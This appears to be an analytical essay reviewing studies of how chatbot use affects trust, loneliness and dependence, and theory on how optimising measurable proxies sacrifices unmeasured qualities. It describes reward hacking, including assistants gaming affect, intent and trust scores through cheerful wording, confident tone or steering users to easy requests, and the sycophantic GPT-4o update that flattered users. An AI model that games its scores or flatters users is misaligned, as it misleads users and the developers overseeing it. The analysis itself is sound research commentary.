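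Comparing average trust between weeks requires that people with the same level of trust give similar answers each week. One item, for example, says the user would feel uncomfortable if their chats with a language model were suddenly blocked. If participants start using an assistant at work during the study, they may agree more strongly in week four without trusting it any more.

At each step, researchers add a restriction to a statistical model and check whether the model fits much worse. A common index of fit, the CFI, has a maximum of 1, and a drop of more than 0.01 usually counts as a failure. In Talk2AI the CFI was 0.891 for the configural model, 0.918 for the metric model and 0.908 for the scalar model. The drop from the metric to the scalar model is 0.010, which is at the usual limit, and Carrillo and colleagues conclude that the scale passed.

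That pass is weak evidence, because the first model already fitted poorly. Its CFI was below the customary minimum of 0.90, and its RMSEA, which measures misfit, was 0.110 (values above 0.10 usually count as poor). Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the model's complexity raised the RMSEA. But the same seven items fitted almost perfectly in a single week (a CFI of 0.998), so the problem probably arises when the model links the weeks together. For instance, people may repeat an idiosyncratic answer to an item each time they see it.

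The four-week test also included 69 people who had never heard of language models when they registered. Carrillo and colleagues had left this group out of the single-week analysis because its members couldn't have had an existing attitude to report. These participants guessed at first and later answered from experience, so the same rating could mean different things at different times.

As users gain experience, they can also change how they interpret a rating scale, which psychologists call response shift. A user might rate their trust 4 out of 5 in week one because the assistant seems infallible, and 4 again in week four because they now know which answers to check. Invariance tests can detect a shift that affects some items more than others, but if users reinterpret every item in the same way, the result looks like a real change in trust. Researchers can address this by having users rate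 the same fictional case each week, such as an assistant that gets one tax question in ten wrong. If those ratings drift, the users' standards have changed.

### How dropout can imitate growing trust

Suppose half of 1,000 users rate their trust at 4 and the other half at 2, and nobody changes their mind. If 80% of the trusting users return for the next survey but only 40% of the others do, the average rating rises from 3.0 to 3.3.

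Dropout in Talk2AI was heavy. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four chats and 770 (29%) remained after quality checks. Keeping only people with complete records prevents the false rise, because every week's average then covers the same people. But it doesn't make the sample representative, because people who enjoy arguing with a chatbot were probably more likely to finish.

The design also limits what the trust scores can show. Participants answered the trust questions before each chat, so the four surveys capture the effects of at most three chats. Carrillo and colleagues encouraged participants to challenge the model and told the model to point out fallacies in their arguments, which is not how most people use an assistant. They randomly assigned each person to one of four models, so a difference in trust between those groups could be caused by the model. A rise in every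 group could have other causes, such as news about AI, because the study had no comparison group without chats. Carrillo and colleagues released the scores for others to analyse and did not estimate a trend in trust.

### A simple rule for how trust changes

One way to describe changing trust is with a rule that updates it after every answer:

new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

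Trust ranges from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 if the user finds the answer right and 0 if they find it wrong, and the rate sets how much each answer changes trust. A larger rate after failures makes trust easier to lose than to gain.

Suppose a user's trust starts at 0.70 and updates at a rate of 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. One success raises trust to 0.70 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.73. A failure then lowers it to 0.73 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.73) = 0.51. It takes five more successes to bring trust back above 0.70, through 0.56, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68 to 0.71.

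The rule also predicts where trust settles. If the assistant is right with probability p, average trust in the long run is:

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.3 × (1 − p))

For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.75. It would settle at 0.90 if the user reacted equally strongly to successes and failures, so a user who reacts more strongly to failures trusts a good assistant too little. But users don't notice every failure. If this user notices only one failure in three and counts the rest as successes, trust settles at about 0.91. That almost matches the assistant's actual accuracy, but only because two mistakes cancel out. A product change that helped users notice errors would lower their trust and make it less accurate unless their reaction to failures also changed.

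The rates of 0.1 and 0.3 are only illustrations. To estimate real ones, researchers need a trust rating before and after each answer and a record of whether the user found the answer right. Talk2AI has only weekly ratings, and most longitudinal trials have people talk about personal topics, where few replies are simply right or wrong. These studies therefore can't establish how well the rule fits people who use chat assistants. A fair test would use the rule to predict each person's next rating and compare its errors with those of a simpler forecast that trust stays the same. That forecast could be hard to improve on over a few weeks if most people's trust barely changes.

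### A month of ChatGPT by text or voice

Researchers have run more experiments on well-being than on trust. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of emotional use. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The four outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes harm.

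The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that personal topics made people slightly lonelier. Many readers will have seen only the earlier findings.

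Those findings were doubtful from the start. The neutral voice lowered loneliness by 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The standard error of that difference should be roughly 0.03, given about 327 people in each group and scores as closely tied to people's starting levels as the paper reports. The difference would then not be statistically significant, yet the first version reported a p-value of 0.005.

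That version also adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT each day. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes and users of the expressive voice 6.16, so the assigned condition affected usage time. Adjusting for a consequence of the assignment can undo the benefit of randomising. Here, the adjustment treats a text user who chats for six minutes, and is unusually keen for that group, as comparable to a voice user for whom six minutes is typical.

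The result that survived is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of experimental condition. In the first version, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, less time with other people, more dependence and more problematic use, even after adjusting for initial scores. This is a correlation, and initial scores can't account for what happens later in the study. For example, someone whose relationship ends in week two may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. To estimate the effect of heavier use, researchers could randomly encourage some participants to chat more and others to chat less.

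The trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly on average over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They took the starting scores for dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the analysis would miss any dependence that formed in the first few days.

### Assistants that seek a relationship

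Two papers changed the assistant's behaviour more directly: *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. It made Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, more or less relationship-seeking. At the top setting the model joked, disclosed things about "itself" and claimed to have feelings, and at the bottom it was cold and formal.

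They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
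| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 | Yes |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 | No |
| Feeling understood by and connected to it (0–100) | +10.3 | Yes |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended (0–100) | +6.0 | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | Yes |
| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool (0–100) | +14.5 | Yes |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | No |
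| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 | No |

Participants were randomly assigned to settings, so these differences are causal. The warmer model had no detectable effect on emotional health over four weeks. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm was very small.

Engagement results changed the most with repeated measurement. In the first session, relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and grown to like the others. A single-session study would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking models.

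Kirk and colleagues argue that "wanting" separated from "liking", as it can in addiction. Sadness at the end of the week's chats rose over the month, while enjoyment of the warmer models fell. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the item "my conversations with the AI are finished this week" meant that the chats were over for good, rather than paused for the weekend as in the first three weeks. Part of the rise may therefore reflect this bigger loss rather than growing attachment.

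When participants were sorted by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, 23% had come to want the model more while liking it less. That share isn't alarming by itself, because about a quarter of people would fall into this group if both trends were noise and unrelated to each other. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. Relationship-seeking models led to about one extra person in this group for every 23 assigned to them, and one for every 11 when the chats were also emotional.

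A behavioural measure gave a less clear result. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They reported more sadness at the ending than those who didn't (66 against 36 out of 100). But the proportion who said goodbye didn't differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, partly because many users of the coldest model did so too.

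People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The topic caused this difference, but the result doesn't show whether emotional chats did harm or political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared both groups with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session. The political group had better emotional health than the one-session group, while the emotional group had about the same. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them, so this comparison can only suggest that people could have spent the time better on activities other than emotional chats.

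The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. The trial therefore shows the vector's overall effect, but can't separate the effect of warmth from that of sycophancy.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues isolated the effect of agreement by giving three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and style and changing only how each responded to the user's views. One affirmed them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. In the longest of the five studies, 1,364 US adults either used one of these versions or were in a control group that didn't use an assistant. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, many of which involved a questionable plan such as ending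 a friendship.

On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group was also more inclined to take personal problems to the assistant, so its preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller (0.19 standard deviations). The sycophantic assistant had no significant effect on time spent with other people, and the three AI groups did not differ in affective well-being.

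The effect on where people would turn for advice appeared early and persisted, so the trial doesn't show harm building up week by week. Among the measures participants completed after every session, only the feeling that the assistant understood them increased over time. It increased even though the assistants kept no memory of earlier sessions, and it also rose with the neutral assistant, but less steeply.

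The control group completed only the first and last surveys, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured social satisfaction during the weeks in between. They can therefore show that sycophantic chats left people less satisfied than neutral ones, but not that people would have been more satisfied with no assistant.

The explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues report that a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the assistant and by other people accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. They randomised the assistant but not this gap. Someone who argued with a partner during the study might feel less understood by people and less satisfied with them, whatever the assistant did.

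Dropout is a smaller worry. In the AI groups, 15.7% of people did not complete all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between those groups. Ibrahim and colleagues handled the missing answers with a method that assumes they can be predicted from the recorded ones. If that assumption is wrong and 15.7% of each group gave no answers about social satisfaction, dropouts from the sycophantic group would have to be about one point more satisfied than those from the neutral group to cancel the difference, which is unlikely.

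### Loneliness over twelve months

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness, and people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more.

The first of these findings came from a single question about emotional isolation. The second came from a broader and more stable measure of social connection, on which chatbot use did not significantly predict any decline. A single question is usually noisier than a full scale, but a very stable scale can miss small changes, so the disagreement doesn't show which measure is right. The paper describes its analyses as exploratory and urges caution.

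We can't conclude that chatbot use causes loneliness, or the reverse, because people weren't assigned to either. Knowing which change came first helps to rule out some explanations, but a third event can still cause both. For example, someone who moves to a new city might start using a chatbot in the first month and not notice how isolated they are until the third. Their chatbot use would then predict their loneliness, even though the move caused both.

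Experiments on companion chatbots have also produced mixed results on loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, studied 183 people and found no significant effect on social health or relationships after 21 days. With two equal groups, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the size of those in the sycophancy trial. Another study, described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reported less loneliness among people who talked to the companion app Replika than in a comparison group after one, three and five months. The result is more impressive because the comparison group had access to counselling and health education, but it is evidence of a causal effect only if participants were randomly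 assigned to the groups.

### Attachment, addiction or delegation

Studies of dependence also differ in what they measure. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed research on "problematic AI use" and found that studies had multiplied without a common framework. Addiction, attachment and delegation lead to different predictions about the user.

Addiction usually involves tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of a person's life, so frequent use alone is not enough to identify it. Attachment, in psychology, is a bond with someone who provides security, and it is often healthy. Fan Yang, a researcher quoted in Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*, argues that generative AI can offer a sense of security similar to the one that underlies such bonds. Delegation is handing over a task. A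 person who asks an assistant to plan every meal may feel nothing for the assistant.

The LLM-D12 questionnaire measures two kinds of dependency separately. Six items cover instrumental dependency, such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy", and six cover relational dependency, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". Users rate each item from 1 to 6. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the two factors in a sample of 387 people, most of them young and university-educated.

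The Turkish version has 11 items instead of the original 12 because one relational item had to be dropped. In that item, users say they share no feelings with the assistant and use it "solely as a tool". Agreement should indicate low dependency, but answers to this item were only weakly related to answers to the others. People may have misread the negative wording, or they may treat an assistant as both a tool and a companion. Total scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

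The scale is also too noisy to follow one person closely. When 55 people answered it again after a week, their two total scores correlated at 0.70. If 0.70 is the scale's reliability, a user's score has to change by about 1.5 standard deviations before an evaluator can be 95% confident that the change isn't measurement error. The average of several hundred people is much more precise, so the LLM-D12 could still detect a small difference between two versions of an assistant.

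A high score doesn't necessarily mean harm. The item "It adds to my social life, making socializing more engaging and interesting" counts towards relational dependency, although many people would consider it a benefit. None of the scale's items cover whether a user has lost sleep, money or friends. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues say that the scale measures strong reliance and doesn't diagnose addiction. To tell whether the reliance is unhealthy, an evaluator would need to ask separately about the rest of the user's life and whether the user has tried and failed to cut down.

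### Trials, field studies and simulations

Mitchell and colleagues, writing in August 2026, compare three ways of studying long-term effects:

| Method | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | They can isolate the effect of one behaviour, such as sycophancy, and pair chat records with tested questionnaires | People drop out, behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
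| Field studies of real use | They cover natural behaviour, many kinds of user and long periods | They can't establish causes, companies hold most of the data, and the records can expose private information |
| Simulated users | Researchers can study dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them | Long simulations become unrealistic, repeat stereotypes and can't reveal risks that are absent from the training data |

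Time is hard to capture in a simulation or a chat record. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation this may be curiosity about the subject, but over ten weekly conversations it may be a sign of a worsening condition. Because the amount of text is similar, an evaluation that ignores the dates could treat both cases alike.

Trials also include very few of the users who cause the most concern. If 0.15% of people show signs of heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's weekly users, a trial as large as Kirk's would include about three of them. The heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. Field studies can find those people but can't show whether the assistant caused their difficulties.

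A company could combine the two methods by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of its assistant for a year and surveying them every month. It would have to stop the experiment if one version appeared to be harming users. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 390 people in each group at the end. If only 29% of participants finished, as in Talk2AI, each group would have to start with about 1,350.

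## Why optimisation can sacrifice what is not measured

A year-long trial gives one result about well-being, while training an assistant takes many thousands of judgements about individual replies. Developers therefore train on signals that are immediate and plentiful, such as which reply a rater prefers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, call this a credit-assignment problem, because the outcomes that matter come late and are hard to observe. The outcomes left out of training don't necessarily get worse. Three decades before the release of ChatGPT, economists worked out when this happens with human employees.

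### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics feared that teachers would neglect what the tests left out.

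In the model, the teacher chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. Pay is a fixed sum plus a reward rate multiplied by the measured result. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best rate is:

best reward rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs, is how much effort the teacher takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one.

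Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 1.5. If each extra hour of test practice takes half an hour away from curiosity, the best rate is 0.25. If it takes away a full hour, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should discourage test practice. But if test practice makes work on curiosity easier and adds half an hour to it, the best rate is 1.75. The case against rewarding what is measurable therefore depends on whether the measured task takes time away from the unmeasured one.

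Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a builder whose customer can measure speed but not care or courtesy. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder can freely shift effort between speed and care, the best contract has no bonus for speed, because even a tiny bonus would draw all the builder's effort to speed. This result assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide it.

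*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, compares designing reward functions to writing contracts, because people can't put everything they want into either. In an assistant, measured and unmeasured goals compete mostly over what a reply contains. For example, a reply to "I'm quitting tomorrow. Tell me I'm right." can't agree completely and also raise a serious doubt.

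### What happens to an omitted quality

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this into a theorem about AI systems. They assume that:

- people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better
- the system's objective, or proxy, rises with some of these attributes and ignores the others
- resources are limited, so once the system has used them up, improving one attribute means reducing another
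- each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall
- the system keeps optimising the same proxy until it gets as high as it can.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources on a measured attribute and raise the proxy further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not be bad, since the theorem gives only the level of the omitted attributes, not how much those attributes matter.

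Suppose an assistant divides 10 units between immediate satisfaction, s, and later welfare, w. The true value is √s + √w, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The developer measures only s, and training raises s from 1 to 10.

| Satisfaction (s) | Later welfare (w) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
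| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Satisfaction and true value rise together up to s = 5, so a developer who checked in that range would find users better off. True value later falls, so early improvement doesn't show that the proxy is safe. A single before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because true value at s = 9 is the same as at the start. True value then falls by 0.84 over the final unit of s alone, which is more than the entire early gain.

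The early gain depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the start, this is 0.50 for satisfaction and 0.17 for welfare, so moving resources from welfare to satisfaction raises true value. The two sensitivities are equal at s = 5, and moving more resources to satisfaction beyond that point lowers true value. If a developer started at s = 5, true value would fall immediately.

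The damage in this example is limited because w can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers larger losses. If an omitted attribute has a low enough floor, full optimisation of an incomplete proxy will end with true value at or below any chosen level, however low. This holds for every such proxy exactly when, for any given level, the possible states at least as good as that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or worse than that level.

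For example, let the true value be −2^(−s) − 2^(−w), so that each unit of welfare lost roughly doubles the damage once w is well below zero. With the same 10 units, optimising s brings the true value to about −32 if w can fall only to −5, and to about −1,024 if it can fall to −10. The theorem doesn't imply that every omission leads to disaster. An assistant can do little harm by ignoring how a user will later feel about a recipe, but much more by ignoring how a user will live after resigning.

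### Partial pursuit of the score

Real assistants don't pursue a score and nothing else. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this with a number λ between 0 and 1, which describes how far behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the developer's actual aims:

weight on a measured quality = λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ) × true weight

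In the satisfaction and welfare example, with all the reward and true weights set to 1, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.9 increases s from 6.1 to 9.9 and lowers the true value from 4.44 to 3.46. At a λ of 0.5, s is 8 and the true value is 4.24.

Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities get less than their ideal share whenever λ is above 0, and call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The result is weaker than it sounds, because the loss can be small and an unmeasured quality can improve while still falling short of the ideal. At a λ of 0.2, the unavoidable loss is only 0.03 out of a possible 4.47. If a more capable model has 30 units to divide and a λ of 0.5, welfare gets 6 units, which is far below the ideal of 15 but more than the 5 it would get from an ideal split of 10.

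Wang and Huang's reply to the objection that one overall score might cover everything is also unconvincing. They argue that a single number leaves almost all of the qualities uncontrolled, but that depends on which qualities affect the number and by how much. A system that maximised √s + √w, which is also a single number, would choose the best split.

### When the missing quality gets a score

The obvious response to an omission is to start measuring what was missing, for example by adding a trust questionnaire or an affect classifier to the reward. The problem then changes from omission to mismeasurement, because the new score will contain errors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can separate a score from the goal behind it:

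- **Regressional.** The score is the goal plus noise, so the top-scoring replies are partly just lucky.
- **Extremal.** The score follows the goal for ordinary replies but not for unusual ones. A little reassurance may help users, while constant reassurance doesn't.
- **Causal.** The score and the goal usually go together for a reason that training removes. People who know an answer tend to sound confident, but training a model to sound confident gives it no new knowledge.
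- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims exploits the score. A product team whose bonuses depend on trust ratings could move the survey to just after an easy task.

Noise alone does less damage than one might expect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero:

expected true quality = average + reliability × (score − average)

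If a trust score has a reliability of 0.5, a reply that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. Higher-scoring replies are still better on average, so this random error wastes effort but doesn't make the assistant worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that an error that adds the same amount to every score is harmless because it doesn't change how replies are ranked.

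Gao and colleagues found a different pattern when they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised for the smaller models' scores, the large model's score rose and then fell. Simple noise can't cause that fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal effects. They didn't expect adversarial effects because their GPT-3-era models weren't capable enough, so the experiments don't show whether current models would produce them.

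The effect of optimising a measure also depends on the size of its rarest errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the errors, selecting ever higher scores keeps improving the goal. This holds even though the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero among the top scores. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, in which the largest errors occur with the worst outcomes. Selecting the highest scores then drives the goal to its minimum.

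Suppose an LLM judge mistakenly gives 1 reply in 1,000 a higher mark than any good reply can earn. If a developer uses the judge to pick the best of 10 replies, there is about a 1% chance that the set contains such a mistake. With 1,000 replies, the chance is 63%. A validation check on 200 random replies would have an 82% chance of finding no such mistake, so a judge can pass validation and still pick bad replies when it chooses from a large set.

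### Gaming affect, intent and trust scores

A score that the assistant can fake may be worse than no score. Suppose the assistant can also devote a units to looking helpful, and each of these adds 2 units to the welfare score but nothing to welfare. The developer now rewards √s + √(w + 2a), which is highest, at 5.48, when s = 3.3, w = 0 and a = 6.7. The true value is then only 1.83, below the 3.16 that resulted from ignoring welfare altogether. If each unit of appearance added only half a unit to the welfare score, less than a unit of real help adds, the assistant would not fake at all and would choose the ideal split.

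It may well be easier to raise a system's scores for affect, user intent and trust than to improve what those scores are meant to measure. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so none of the examples below requires an intention to deceive.

| Construct | Rewarded score | How it could rise without helping the user | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | Positive emotion in the user's last message | Cheerful wording, or ending with "Feeling better now?" | The user's own report the next day |
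| Intent | Share of requests that the assistant understood | Steering users towards easy requests | Separate rates for clear and vague requests |
| Trust | Users' trust ratings | A confident tone | The gap between expected and actual accuracy |

The affect score can rise even when users feel no better, because people tend to answer cheerfulness politely. A user who is still frightened may write "yes, thanks!", and the classifier would score that as an improvement.

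Steering users toward simple requests can raise an assistant's intent score while its understanding gets worse. Suppose an assistant understands 95% of clear requests and 60% of vague ones, and users send equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 77.5%. After training, it answers vague messages by suggesting simple tasks, such as drafting a resignation letter for a user who wanted to hear "you're right". As a result, 90% of requests are now clear, and the assistant understands 93% of those and 55% of the vague ones. Its overall rate has risen to 89.2%, although it now understands a smaller share of both clear and vague requests.

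A trust score may reward answers that sound expert but lack substance. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), for instance, a legal model's reward for citations and legal phrasing rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed flat. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the false-pass rate, which is how often a judge passes work that failed, as a simple indicator of this problem in LLM judges. The equivalent for users is over-reliance, which a developer could measure before and after training.

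### When neglect does not follow

In the theorem, the measured and omitted qualities compete, but they may rise together. A clear explanation of notice periods pleases the user and also helps them later. Suppose each unit of satisfaction adds back half a unit of welfare, so that w = 10 − s + 0.5s. Raising s from 1 to 10 increases the true value from 4.08 to 5.40, the highest possible, although welfare falls from 9.5 to 5. With a smaller spillover of 0.2, the true value peaks at 4.74 when s is about 7 and then falls to 4.58, still above its starting point of 4.03. A modest spillover can therefore make satisfaction a good target, or at least a harmless one.

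Developers who train a model on what users like usually cite a correlation as evidence, because replies that users like also tend to help them. That correlation describes the current model's replies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows that it does not constrain the true reward for behaviour that the current model never produces, and training can lead to such behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about correlations in general, but adds that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful.

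Optimisation may also stop before it does any damage. Gao and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from its original behaviour with d, the square root of a statistic called the KL divergence. When they picked the best of n replies, true quality followed this curve:

change in true quality = d × (α − βd)

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation and β the harm that builds up. Quality peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α / β. Picking the best of 16 replies gives a d of about 1.4, and picking the best of 1,000 gives only 2.4, so d grows slowly as the number of replies increases. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with up to 1,000 replies and then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

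*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a general class of selection methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once as optimisation pressure increases. Stopping at the reversal would solve the problem, but a developer who can't measure welfare can't tell when it happens. Gao and colleagues could find it because their "true" quality was itself a model's score, available for every reply.

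Small steps are safer only if the developer checks between them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact condition for training a model to imitate its own highest-scoring behaviour. One round improves the true objective only if, among the options the model currently chooses from, those that score above average on the proxy also tend to be better on the true objective. In the satisfaction and welfare example, this condition holds at s = 3 but not at s = 7, so a check before the first round can't show whether the fourth will help.

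The last possibility is that the model already has the quality that isn't measured. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people give honest advice, and developers often add examples of good replies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that the system's only connection to people's interests is its proxy. Holmstrom and Milgrom, by contrast, assume that teachers would teach some creative thinking even without a reward for it.

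Two models imply different answers about whether such habits survive training on a score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder abandons care as soon as there is any bonus for speed, because the builder had no reason to favour care or speed. In Wang and Huang's model, the unmeasured quality keeps a weight of (1 − λ) and shrinks gradually as λ rises. An assistant that objects to a rash resignation only because nothing has yet rewarded it for agreeing would behave like the builder. An assistant with a more robust habit of objecting would lose it slowly, and light training might hardly affect the habit.

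### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

A developer could save copies of a model at several stages of training on user satisfaction, randomly assign consenting users to them, and survey the users a month later. The survey would need a measure of welfare that was not used in training. If the reward also included a welfare score, comparing that score with the survey would show whether training had neglected welfare or the model had learned to raise the score without improving welfare.

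| Explanation | Satisfaction score | Welfare score, if used in training | Independent measure of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The qualities rise together | Rises | Rises | Rises at every stage |
| Training sacrifices an omitted quality | Rises | None | Falls, perhaps only at later stages |
| Training games the welfare score | Rises or falls | Rises | Flat or falling |
| The model keeps a quality it already had | Rises | None | Flat |

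Several stages are necessary because the first and last can look the same, as they do at s = 1 and s = 9. A flat result also needs a narrow confidence interval. To show that a quality came from the training data, the developer could repeat the experiment with a starting model that hadn't seen the relevant examples. To find out whether a rising quality is still being held back, they could compare the model with one trained on both satisfaction and welfare.

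Existing trials provide only suggestive evidence. Kirk and colleagues found that making a model more relationship-seeking made it more engaging without detectably changing people's emotional health, which resembles the last row. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant made people feel increasingly understood but left them less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did, which is closer to a sacrifice. Both trials changed the assistant's behaviour directly instead of varying how long it trained on a score, so they can't show where a turning point lies.

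The independent measure stops being independent if a developer uses it to choose between versions, because that choice is itself a form of optimisation. If the measure has a reliability of 0.5 and the developer uses it to pick the best of 20 versions that really differ, the top-scoring version will score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, but only half of that lead is expected to be real. The developer would need new data, and preferably a different measure, to find out how good that version is.

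## Cases where user approval and user benefit came apart

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the assistant too eager to please. Users in the company's tests had liked the new version. This is the best-documented case of a developer training on users' approval and getting a worse assistant, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the incident alone doesn't establish what caused the problem. Other studies have tested parts of the likely explanation separately.

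### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The main account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the updated model's release. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A message like "I'm quitting tomorrow. Tell me I'm right." invites this behaviour.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to memory.

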